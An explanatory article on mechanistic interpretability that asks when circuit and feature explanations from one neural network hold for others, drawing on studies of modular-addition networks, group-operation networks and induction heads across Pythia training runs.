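# When a mechanistic explanation of one neural network holds for others

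## What a circuit or feature explanation claims, and about which models

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Training, not a programmer, sets its constants, called weights, so nobody knows in advance what each part does. Researchers work out what some parts of a trained network compute, then test their explanation by altering those parts and observing the output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that in one sense there is nothing left to discover, since every weight and intermediate number can be inspected. But a full list of those numbers doesn't help a person understand the network, so researchers look for a simpler algorithm that still accurately describes the computation.

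Most circuit and feature studies start from one trained network and one kind of input. Whether the result holds for other networks depends a good deal on what the researchers claimed.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which predict the next token of a text. A token is a word or part of one. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Vectors are hundreds of numbers long in small models and sometimes tens of thousands long in large ones. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, has 12 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feedforward part, or MLP, which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into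 a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary.

Each part reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the earlier layers. If layer 2 adds information about the previous word, layer 9 can still use it unless a layer in between has subtracted it.

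The attention part consists of several attention heads side by side, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small. If $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, then a head's output at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j .$$

The number $A_{ij}$ measures how strongly position $i$ "attends" to position $j$, and for each $i$ these numbers sum to one over all $j$. The head computes them with two further matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which therefore determine where the head takes information from. A previous-token head, for example, puts nearly all its attention on the position just before the current one. $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies and in what form. Heads in the same layer do not use one another's results, and the layer's output is the sum of their outputs.

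### Features, circuits and the tests for them

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, identify features with directions in a layer's activations, meaning weighted combinations of its neurons. Sometimes a single neuron is enough to represent a feature. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, they found neurons that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. But often one neuron can't be matched to one feature, as with another InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have nothing obvious in common.

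A circuit is a part of a network that produces some behaviour. Olah and colleagues use the word for features and the weights that connect them. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) use it more coarsely, for a set of components such as attention heads and the connections between them. Their circuit is a set of 26 heads in GPT-2 small that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The difference matters when comparing networks, because two networks could represent the same features with quite different sets of heads.

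Researchers test whether a component matters by removing it, which they call ablation. A crude way to ablate a head is to set its output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, probably because later layers depend on the head's average output. So they instead replaced each head's output with its average over a set of reference sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. That average preserves the information that a name belongs in this position, but not which name it was.

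An interchange intervention is more specific. As Geiger and colleagues define it, the network runs on one input, the base, but one component is given the value it would have had on another input, the source. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that one component holds the sum of the first two. With 1, 2, 3 as the base and 4, 5, 6 as the source, the swap should change the answer from 6 (1 + 2 + 3) to 12 (4 + 5 + 3). If it gives any other answer, the hypothesis is wrong. *PLOT* (2026) uses this method to check which sites in a network correspond to which variables of a proposed algorithm.

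Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone reproduces what the whole network does. On Wang and colleagues' test sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a logit 3.56 higher than the wrong one. With everything outside the circuit ablated, this gap differed by 0.46, so they credit the circuit with 87% of the full model's performance. A circuit can score well on faithfulness and still be an incomplete explanation. If a network runs two identical circuits in parallel and answers correctly when either one succeeds, each alone is perfectly faithful, but an explanation that mentions only one misses half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues found a milder case in practice. A cruder circuit they built for comparison came within 0.1 of the full model's performance, but random ablations easily showed that it was incomplete.

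All these scores are averages over a set of inputs and a set of interventions. Geiger and colleagues make this explicit in their graded definition of faithfulness, which requires choosing a probability distribution over interventions, a measure of distance between outcomes and a statistic to summarise the distances. A different distribution can change the score even when the network stays the same. The 87% therefore applies to GPT-2 small on sentences from 15 templates, under one kind of ablation.

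### One trained network and four ways beyond it

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott (2025) defines the unit of study, a model instance, as a system with a particular architecture, set of starting weights and training dataset. GPT-2 small, as OpenAI released it, is one instance. Training the same architecture on the same text from different random starting weights produces another instance, even if the two score alike on every benchmark.

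One can try to extend an explanation beyond its original case in four directions. The smallest step is to keep the same trained model and change the inputs. Wang and colleagues did this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, and some heads in the circuit attended to a word that the original analysis had not covered.

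The other three directions change the instance. A new training run keeps the architecture and data but changes the random choices, mainly the starting weights. A new size or model family changes the architecture and usually the data as well. When Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, they again found a small set of heads acting directly on the output, but not all of those heads attended to the two names. Further training exposes the same model to more data and changes its weights, so an old circuit diagram may no longer fit. In the Pythia models, a family of language models released with checkpoints from throughout training, Trott found that strong previous-token attention emerges at around 1,000 training steps, so a map of the heads at step 100 would not have included it.

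An explanation's success in one direction is weak evidence that it will succeed in the others. A circuit could explain a behaviour on every input in one network but exist in no other network, or it could appear in every training run but work only for sentences of a narrow form.

### The universality hypothesis

Olah and colleagues made three deliberately speculative claims in their essay. The last, the universality hypothesis, is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They compared their position to early cell theory, where one of Theodor Schwann's three founding claims was badly wrong but stating it clearly was still useful.

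Their evidence came from image classifiers. They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for a boundary between coarse and fine texture, in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, which differ in design. They had also seen some low-level features in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual ImageNet collection. They called this evidence anecdotal, and it is, because it covers only a couple of low-level features in the early layers of one kind of network. They said that better evidence would require characterising several features properly in each of many models, and then showing that the same pattern of weights connects them. Correlated activity isn't enough, because a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies will fire on many of the same pictures and still be different features.

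If the hypothesis is true in its strongest sense, Olah and colleagues imagine a "periodic table of visual features" that researchers would fill in once and then consult for each new model. If it is mostly false, researchers could still study circuits, but they would have to focus on a few socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year. If it is partly true, some lessons would carry over between models and others would have to be relearned for each one.

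Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, restate the hypothesis more cautiously, as a claim about models trained on similar tasks, and distinguish two versions. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds only that there are common principles, which each network implements in a somewhat arbitrary way. The weak version makes the in-between case more specific, since a researcher could know every possible solution and still have to examine a given network to find out which ones it uses. The paper also argues that lessons from toy networks transfer to the large models people use if universality holds, and that effort should otherwise shift to automated methods that can work on those large models directly.

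### Describing one model and generalising about many

Some interpretability papers don't need universality. A researcher who wants to know how GPT-2 small picks "Mary" only has to list the heads involved and test them. Trott borrows two terms from psychology, calling work that characterises a single case "idiographic" and work that seeks general conclusions "nomothetic", and argues that interpretability mostly aspires to be nomothetic but is idiographic in practice. Wang and colleagues, for example, describe one model and defend the choice by analogy with model organisms, since close study of one species has taught biologists a great deal about others.

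The analogy works only if there is a reason to expect the next species to be similar. A general claim is about some population of models, and the models studied are a sample from it. Trott observes that nobody has said what a representative sample of language models would be, and that the available models exist because of particular research or commercial interests. Pythia is a rare exception because researchers built it for this sort of comparison, and it includes nine additional training runs at several small sizes.

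Trott argues that even if software could find the circuit in any new model, somebody would still have to describe how thousands of circuit maps resemble or differ from one another, which takes the same concepts as extrapolating from old models. That seems right, though extrapolation matters less wherever a new model is easy to examine directly.

### Why head numbers do not carry over

Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary paper on Pythia-14M, which has six layers of four heads each. The paper reports that heads 1 and 2 of layer 4 are "noun phrase heads" that link adjectives to their nouns. The question is whether someone who retrains the model from a new seed should expect to find such heads in the same positions.

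An attention head's number within its layer is arbitrary, because the layer adds up its heads' outputs and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) sets out the algebra, which shows that swapping all four matrices of head 1 with those of head 3 leaves the layer's output unchanged. Pythia-14M has six layers of four heads each. Four heads can be ordered in 24 ways, so the model has 24⁶, or about 191 million, versions with different head numbering and identical outputs on every input.

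Neither random initialization nor training favours any of these orderings, because every head in a layer of a standard transformer starts with weights drawn from the same distribution and is trained the same way. If one noun-phrase head forms in layer 4 on the next run, it has one chance in four of being head 2. "Head 2 in layer 4 does X" can therefore be an accurate description of one instance but is no better than a guess about another. The same goes for neurons in the feedforward layers. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) shows that they can also be reordered without changing the network's function.

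Layer 4 works on what layers 1 to 3 have added to the residual stream, so swapping two layers, unlike swapping two heads within a layer, generally changes the output. The label "layer 4" might therefore mean something in a second network. Although heads can be renumbered without changing the output, two training runs may differ in ways that no renumbering can undo.

### Five respects in which circuits can correspond

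If the numbers don't carry over from one model to another, a general claim has to be about something else. Trott lists five candidates, drawing on neuroscience, where researchers have to compare brains that all differ. The sample claims below apply his scheme to the imaginary noun-phrase heads.

| Respect | What matches across instances | Sample claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Function | What the components do | Every Pythia-14M training run contains heads that link adjectives to their nouns. |
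| Position | The layer, counted absolutely or as a fraction of total depth | Noun-phrase heads sit about halfway up the network in all Pythia sizes. |
| Time of development | The point in training at which the components appear | Noun-phrase heads form after about 2 billion training tokens. |
| Relations to other parts | What the components take input from or feed into | Noun-phrase heads sit in the layer right after a previous-token head. |
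| Place in weight space | The region or geometric arrangement of the weights | The weights of noun-phrase heads fall in the same region in every run. |

On Trott's account, two circuits do the same thing to the extent that they meet the same functional criteria, for instance that knocking out either one changes its model's behaviour in a similar way. He grants that function is probably the only one of his five respects that is strictly necessary, and considers the objection that it is also sufficient, which would make the other four redundant. He replies that the other four add information. Two circuits that pass the same functional test and also form at the same stage of training are more plausibly the same mechanism than two that only pass the test. If they form at different stages, the difference may be due to a known factor, such as model size.

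Components of two models can also match in one respect but not another. Layer 3 of 6 and layer 12 of 24 have the same relative position but different absolute positions. When Trott compared previous-token heads across Pythia runs and sizes, the heads appeared at closely matching times in training, but their locations in the network matched much less. A mechanism's definition sometimes includes the relations between its components. An induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it, works together with a previous-token head, so a network without that pairing doesn't have the circuit.

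Of the five respects, position in weight space is the hardest to make precise. Reordering heads moves a function from one set of weights to another. Within a single head, multiplying $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix and $W_K$ by its inverse transpose leaves the attention pattern unchanged. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) concludes that what a head does depends only on two matrix products, one of the query and key weights and one of the value and output weights. Elhage and colleagues add that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, leaves the network's behavior unchanged. Two networks can therefore behave identically with very different weights, so a claim that a function occupies the same region in both means little until its author says how they aligned the networks. Trott knew of no study that had compared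 positions in weight space across models, even for induction heads, which researchers have compared in the other four respects.

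## Modular addition and group operations in small networks

The universality hypothesis is easiest to test on networks that do arithmetic with a small, fixed set of numbers. A researcher can explain nearly everything inside such a network, then retrain it from as many random seeds as needed. Because mathematicians understand the task completely, the researcher can also list many of the solutions a network might find before looking inside it.

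### Adding numbers on a circle

Addition modulo $p$ wraps around after $p$, as the hours on a clock wrap around after 12. Nine hours after five o'clock is two o'clock, so 5 + 9 = 2 modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of those pairs right but still failed on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

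The trained network starts by placing each number on a circle. Its embedding, the table that converts a token into a vector, gives the number $a$ the coordinates $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/p$. The whole number $k$ is the frequency. At frequency 1 consecutive numbers sit side by side, and at frequency 14 each number sits 14 places further round than the one before. The attention and MLP layers then multiply these coordinates to get the position of the sum. If $\alpha$ stands for the angle $w_k a$ and $\beta$ for the angle $w_k b$, they use the identity

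$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

and its counterpart for the sine. The last step gives each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is the right answer.

With a single circle, the right answer barely outscores the best wrong one (1 against 0.998, modulo 113). The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and no wrong answer scores well on all five. Ablating those five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance. Ablating all the others slightly improved it, which is good evidence that the explanation leaves out little of importance. The results were broadly the same with other numbers of layers and other prime moduli, so it seemed that this might be how transformers learn to do modular addition.

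### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that small changes to a network's design can produce a different algorithm. They called the algorithm described above the clock and the new one the pizza. Both start by representing numbers as points on a circle, and the example of 5 + 9 modulo 12 at frequency 1 shows where they differ.

Twelve numbers on a circle are 30° apart, so 5 is at 150° and 9 is at 270°. The clock adds the angles to get 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2.

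The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, 0.5 from the centre, in the direction 210°. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is the same angle as 60°, so the answer is again 2. The doubling is necessary because pairs with the same sum can have midpoints on opposite sides of the centre. For example, 1 + 1 is also 2, but its midpoint is at 30°, directly opposite 210°, and both angles double to 60°.

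The pizza needs simpler operations. Adding two angles requires multiplying a quantity that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$, which attention can do, whereas averaging two points requires only addition. The network can then roughly double the angle using absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. An MLP can build absolute values from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. In the example, this approximation gives an answer of about 63° instead of 60°, but that is still nearest to 2.

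But the pizza fails when the two inputs lie opposite each other. The numbers 1 and 7 sit at 30° and 210°, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction to double. The same happens with 2 and 8 and with 3 and 9. These three pairs have different sums (8, 10 and 0), but they all end up at the same point, so nothing later in the network can tell them apart. In general the midpoint's distance from the centre is $|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|$, and this factor is the difference between the two algorithms' scores:

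$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = |\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

Zhong and colleagues worked modulo 59. Since 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but at frequency 1 two numbers 29 apart have a midpoint less than 0.03 from the centre. Using several frequencies helps because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle usually isn't on another. A pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when the researchers cut it down to one circle, and 91.4% with three. A clock network with three circles still got every sum right.

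"The Clock and the Pizza" tests which designs lead to which algorithm by training many transformers with different attention rates. At a rate of 0, the network attends equally to both numbers regardless of their values, and at 1 it has ordinary learned attention. The paper classifies the trained networks with two measurements. The first is whether the score of the correct answer depends on the distance between the inputs, as the pizza formula requires. The second is whether a small change to one input's embedding affects the output in the same way as the same change to the other's, which should be true for the pizza algorithm but not for the clock. Networks with low attention rates used the pizza algorithm and those with high rates used the clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate before they switched to the clock.

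Only a minority of the networks used the clock or pizza algorithm. Just 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers had embeddings that passed the test for circles. The others arranged the numbers along lines or in more tangled curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

### From addition to other groups

Addition modulo $p$ is an example of a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two into a third. The rule must be associative, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. Another example is $S_5$, the 120 ways of reordering five objects, where combining two reorderings means carrying out one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order can affect the result.

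Chughtai and colleagues proposed one algorithm for every finite group. It relies on representations, which assign each element a matrix in such a way that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. To combine $a$ and $b$, the network would

1. look up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$,
2. multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$,
3. score each candidate $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$.

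The trace is largest when that product is the identity matrix, which happens when $c = ab$. For addition modulo 113, the matrices are rotations, and multiplying two rotations adds their angles, so the clock is a special case. Each group has a fixed list of irreducible representations, from which all its other representations are built. For modular addition, each frequency corresponds to one irreducible representation. $S_5$ has six irreducible representations besides the trivial one, which assigns the same number to every element.

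Chughtai and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds for each combination, and also ran 50 seeds of the MLP on $S_5$. They report that every network implements the algorithm. Averaged over seeds, a few representations accounted for at least 93% of the variance in the tables that convert elements to vectors and back, for every group and architecture.

Which representations a network learned depended on the seed. Most of the 50 $S_5$ runs learned two, typically the one-dimensional "sign" representation, which only tracks whether a reordering takes an odd or even number of swaps, and the four-dimensional "standard" representation. Some runs learned more, or learned others, but none learned the six-dimensional one. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than MLPs despite having more parameters. The researchers had expected networks to learn the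 simplest representations. Networks did learn simpler ones somewhat more often, but simplicity didn't explain which ones they learned. The standard representation appeared more often than another four-dimensional one that would perform better for the same total weight.

This is why they conclude in favour of weak universality and against strong universality. The 50 runs still give a rough estimate of how likely a new $S_5$ network is to contain each representation.

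### Matrices or cosets?

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup for $S_5$ and $S_6$, the reorderings of six objects, and reached a different conclusion about the algorithm. They noticed that almost every neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values, and that each value corresponded to a coset. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the full one, such as all the reorderings that leave object 5 where it is. A coset is the set produced by combining every element of a subgroup with one fixed element, such as all the reorderings that move object 5 to place 1.

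Suppose a neuron has to detect whether two reorderings, one after the other, take object 5 to place 1. If the first moves object 5 to place 3, for example, the second has to move whatever is in place 3 to place 1. So the neuron has to compare the place where the first reordering puts object 5 with the place from which the second moves an object to place 1. Each has five possible values. In the solution that Stander and colleagues describe, the network encodes one place as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 and the other as the same numbers with opposite signs, so the two add to zero exactly when the places match.

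A ReLU unit also outputs zero when its input is negative, so a zero output alone doesn't prove a match, and the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. Together, the 25 combinations of object and place identify any of the 120 reorderings. This account doesn't involve matrix multiplication.

Both teams studied the same architecture on the same task, and both supported their explanation with interventions on the network. Their disagreement is a problem for generalising from such work, because researchers need to know whether an explanation is correct for the network studied before they can ask whether it holds for others.

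Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that the teams led by Chughtai and Stander had missed. In the standard representation of $S_5$, the matrices permute five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. If a neuron measures how far one of these vectors points in a fixed direction after the permutation, it can take only five values, one for each vector. This structure includes both the matrices that Chughtai's team claimed to find and the few distinct values that Stander's team noticed.

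They also tested the explanation unusually strictly, by writing a program that uses it to calculate from a trained network's weights an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach, without trying every input. For 45% of their $S_5$ networks, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy, and it ran three times faster than checking all the inputs. They couldn't get useful guarantees from the earlier explanations alone. The guarantee was weaker for the other 55% of networks. Those networks may still work the same way, since a guarantee can be lower than a network's actual accuracy, but the explanation is much better established for some training runs than for others.

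Theory now partly explains why representations keep appearing. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that, under an idealised form of training from random starting weights, each neuron in a two-layer network almost surely converges to a single irreducible representation.

### One algorithm for modular addition?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clock networks, pizza networks and plain MLPs all implement one abstract algorithm. They model it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, it could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, the only number on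 that list that does.

Each list is a coset. Modulo a prime such as 59 there are no useful cosets, so on this account the network uses approximate ones, which are runs of neighbouring numbers on one of its circles. The order on the circle starts 0, 1, 2, 3 at frequency 1 and 0, 30, 1, 31, 2 at frequency 2. Each neuron responds to a stretch of its own circle that contains the right answer, and only the right answer scores highly on all the circles.

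According to the theory, if a network's frequencies are random, the number that suffices for a clear gap between right and wrong answers grows only logarithmically with the modulus. For modulus 113, the formula implies that six frequencies are enough, with 90% probability, for the right answer to score above every wrong one by a tenth of the maximum. The main network in the study by Nanda and colleagues had five. McCracken and colleagues then trained clocks, pizzas and MLPs on moduli of very different sizes and found that the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically. One exception is an MLP with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learns every available frequency (29 for modulus 59). Adding an embedding or another layer reduces the number to a handful, and the researchers say they don't know why.

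In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, the same five researchers and two others go further and argue that the clock does not occur in practice (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They grouped first-layer neurons by frequency and examined the shape each group's inputs trace out over every pair of numbers. A clock should produce a circle, because only the sum matters. Even in a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released, they found a filled disc, which is what adding two points on a circle produces. Across hundreds of their own networks, neurons in pizza and clock designs responded most strongly to nearly the same pairs of inputs. The difference between the two designs was about a fifth of the difference between either one and a plain MLP that adds the embeddings. A network that keeps the two embeddings separate instead of adding them gave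 a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Since the disc is a flattened projection of that torus, the researchers describe all these networks as variants of one solution.

One way to test a unifying description is to ask what it would tell someone about a network that they haven't opened yet.

| Question about a new network trained to add modulo 59 | What the shared description predicts |
| --- | --- |
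| How do first-layer neurons respond? | As a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$, usually at one frequency |
| How many frequencies does it use? | A handful, if it has trainable embeddings |
| What shape do they trace at one frequency? | A disc if the design adds the embeddings, a torus if it keeps them separate |
| Which frequencies? | No prediction, since the theory treats them as random |
| How many neurons for each frequency? | No prediction |
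| With all but one frequency removed, which sums go wrong? | No prediction without knowing how the network combines its inputs |

The first three predictions are useful, and a researcher could easily disprove them if they were wrong. They also apply to designs that had seemed unrelated. The abstract account may cover some of the networks that Zhong and colleagues set aside as non-circular, because plotting waves of different frequencies against each other produces tangled curves like the ones they saw.

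The last row shows what the abstraction loses. When Zhong and colleagues cut each network down to one circle, the pizza network had zero accuracy for certain distances between the inputs, while the clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the distance. The description in terms of approximate cosets fits either result, so someone who wants to predict the effect of an ablation still needs to know whether the network is a clock or a pizza.

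The experiment seems to count against the stronger claim that clock networks are really pizzas, because a network with only a disc at one frequency should struggle with nearly opposite inputs. Learned attention, which changes with the inputs, may contribute something that can't be seen in the shape of the first layer. Until somebody explains this result, it seems safer to say that the two designs share most of their first-layer geometry than that they run the same algorithm.

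Extending the idea to all groups is even more speculative. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group will use exact or approximate cosets, and cite the coset circuits in $S_5$ as support. But they concede that they haven't examined the groups between modular addition and the full permutation groups. They also argue that the coset findings refute the matrix account, whereas Wu and colleagues treat the two as compatible.

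### What this implies for language models

These experiments are strong evidence that training networks of the same design on the same data doesn't always produce the same internal solution. The $S_5$ runs differed only in their seeds, yet they learned different representations. Because even a small network can serve as a counterexample, we can't assume that two language models with equal scores work the same way internally. Toy networks can't show how often language models differ in this way.

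These tasks also can't show whether an explanation holds on unfamiliar kinds of input, because they have none. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which follows the setup of Stander and colleagues, notes that its test set contains only new combinations of familiar elements. A researcher can run a network on all 14,400 pairs in $S_5$, but not on every English sentence.

The reason circles recur in networks trained on modular addition may not apply to language models. According to *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026), a network that has learned that the order and grouping of the numbers don't matter will arrange them in a closed loop. That would explain why periodic features also appear in very different systems, such as the image generator in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), which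 produces a picture of the answer from pictures of the two numbers. Few language tasks have such exact symmetries, so if circuits recur across language models, the cause is probably something else, such as shared training text or the transformer design.

Language models learn arithmetic alongside everything else, from numbers written in text, and mostly without a modulus. They might still represent numbers as points on circles, but only experiments on language models can show whether they do. Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge this limit on their own results, which they did not test on larger models or practical tasks. They suggest studying induction heads next, a circuit that researchers can look for in both toy transformers and full language models.

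## Previous-token heads and induction heads

The induction circuit is probably the best candidate for a mechanism that recurs across language models. It consists of two attention heads in different layers and lets a transformer continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. Elhage and colleagues described it in 2021 in a very small model. Researchers have since asked whether other models have it and how much of their behaviour it explains.

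### How two heads continue a repeated pattern

Suppose "Mr Tolliver" appears in a story, and "Mr" appears again a page later. If "Mr" is token A and "Tolliver" is token B, the text runs A B … A, and B is a good guess for the next token. The circuit predicts B in three steps.

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from B to the position just before it and copies A's identity into the residual stream at B. The vector there now holds two pieces of information: this token is B, and the one before it was A.
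2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second A, with the copied information at every earlier position. The best match is at B, the position that holds a copied A.
3. The induction head copies B's identity to the current position, which raises B's logit.

The two heads have to be in different layers because of how attention works. A head scores each earlier position $j$ from the current position $i$ by

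$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j),$$

and then turns the scores into attention weights. In the first layer, $x_j$ contains only the token at position $j$ and perhaps its position number, so the score can't depend on the token before it. After a previous-token head has added its output, the vector is roughly

$$x_j \approx e(t_j) + u(t_{j-1}),$$

where $e(t_j)$ represents the token itself and $u(t_{j-1})$ the token before it. The induction head's $W_K$ reads mainly the second term, so the score is high wherever the preceding token matches the current one. Its $W_V$ reads the first term, because that is the token to copy. A standard one-layer transformer therefore can't have induction heads.

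The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. The induction heads still attended to the right positions. When the current token has no earlier occurrence, these heads attend to a special token at the start of the text and have almost no effect.

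*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence in GPT-2 of a second way to build an induction head. An early head attends from the second A back to the first A and copies the first A's position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there, which is B. This works only if the model adds position information to the residual stream, as GPT-2 does. Both versions produce the same attention pattern in the later head and the same prediction, so someone who tests only for those would wrongly conclude that a model using one version has the same mechanism as a model using the other.

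### What the early studies established at each size

Elhage and colleagues worked out the circuit from the weights of a two-layer transformer with no MLPs. One head in its first layer attended mostly to the previous token, and several heads in the second layer used that head's output. The evidence is very direct, but it comes from one small and unusually simple model.

To find out whether induction heads matter in larger models, Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers, with one training run for each. The small models had one to six layers, some with MLPs and some without, and the "full-scale" models ranged from 13 million parameters in 4 layers to 13 billion in 40. MLPs made the circuit too hard to read from the weights, so the researchers defined induction heads by their behaviour instead. A head counts as an induction head if, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, it attends to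 the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token and raises that token's logit.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines in-context learning as predicting later tokens in a text better than early ones. The paper scores it by how much lower the model's loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. In models with more than one layer, the score jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. At a score of 0.4, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed during the same period of training. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

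To check that the connection was causal, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix the previous token's key into the current one:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}.$$

The model learns $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing proportion between 0 and 1. The mixing gives a single layer the information that a previous-token head would normally supply. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier. The researchers also ablated individual heads in the small models, more than 50,000 times across different stages of training, and graded the resulting evidence themselves.

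| Models | Evidence that induction heads produce some in-context learning | Evidence that they produce most of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small, without MLPs | Strong, from ablations | Strong, from ablations |
| Small, with MLPs | Strong, from ablations | Medium, from ablations |
| Full-scale, up to 13 billion parameters | Medium, from correlations and knowledge of the mechanism | Medium, from correlations |

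"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" has no ablations for its full-scale models, partly because the compute needed to test every head grows faster than the model does. For those models, the paper relies on every measured curve looking the same as in the small ones. This is a reasonable argument, though the paper adds that large models often behave quite differently from small ones.

The study also could not show how much depends on the seed, because each model was trained only once and all the models trained on a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order. A separate set of small models trained only on books went through the same change, so the timing isn't specific to one dataset. Separating the effect of the seed from other factors took repeated runs of the same design.

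### Nine training runs at four sizes

Trott studied previous-token heads, the first half of the induction circuit, in 36 training runs of Pythia: the nine extra seeds at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). He examined each run at 16 checkpoints, most of them from the first 1,000 of its 143,000 steps. The input was ten English stories of about 1,000 words each.

For every head $h$ he calculated the average attention from each token to the one before it. In a sentence of $n$ tokens this is

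$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,i-1),$$

where $A_h$ holds the head's attention weights. A perfect previous-token head would score 1. To compare the timing across runs, Trott took the highest-scoring head in each run at each checkpoint.

That maximum rose sharply at around 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, in all four sizes. A single curve fitted to all the runs, with only the logarithm of the training step as input, explained 95% of the variance ($R^2 = 0.95$). Some of that fit is to be expected, since any quantity that starts low and ends high in every run will follow a common curve fairly well. The early checkpoints are also far apart, so the onset could fall anywhere between about 500 and 2,000 steps. But pairs of runs at the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, against 0.95 for pairs of different sizes, so the seed seems to have very little effect on when these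 heads appear.

Model size had a small effect. Larger models developed previous-token attention slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached a higher peak. Their trajectories were also more alike than those of smaller models, which gives some reason to hope that this regularity continues beyond 410 million parameters.

In Pythia-14M, however, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, they showed only a weak tendency to form in the middle layers. When Trott divided previous-token attention by the attention a head gives to the current token, the results on layer position changed, but the results on timing did not.

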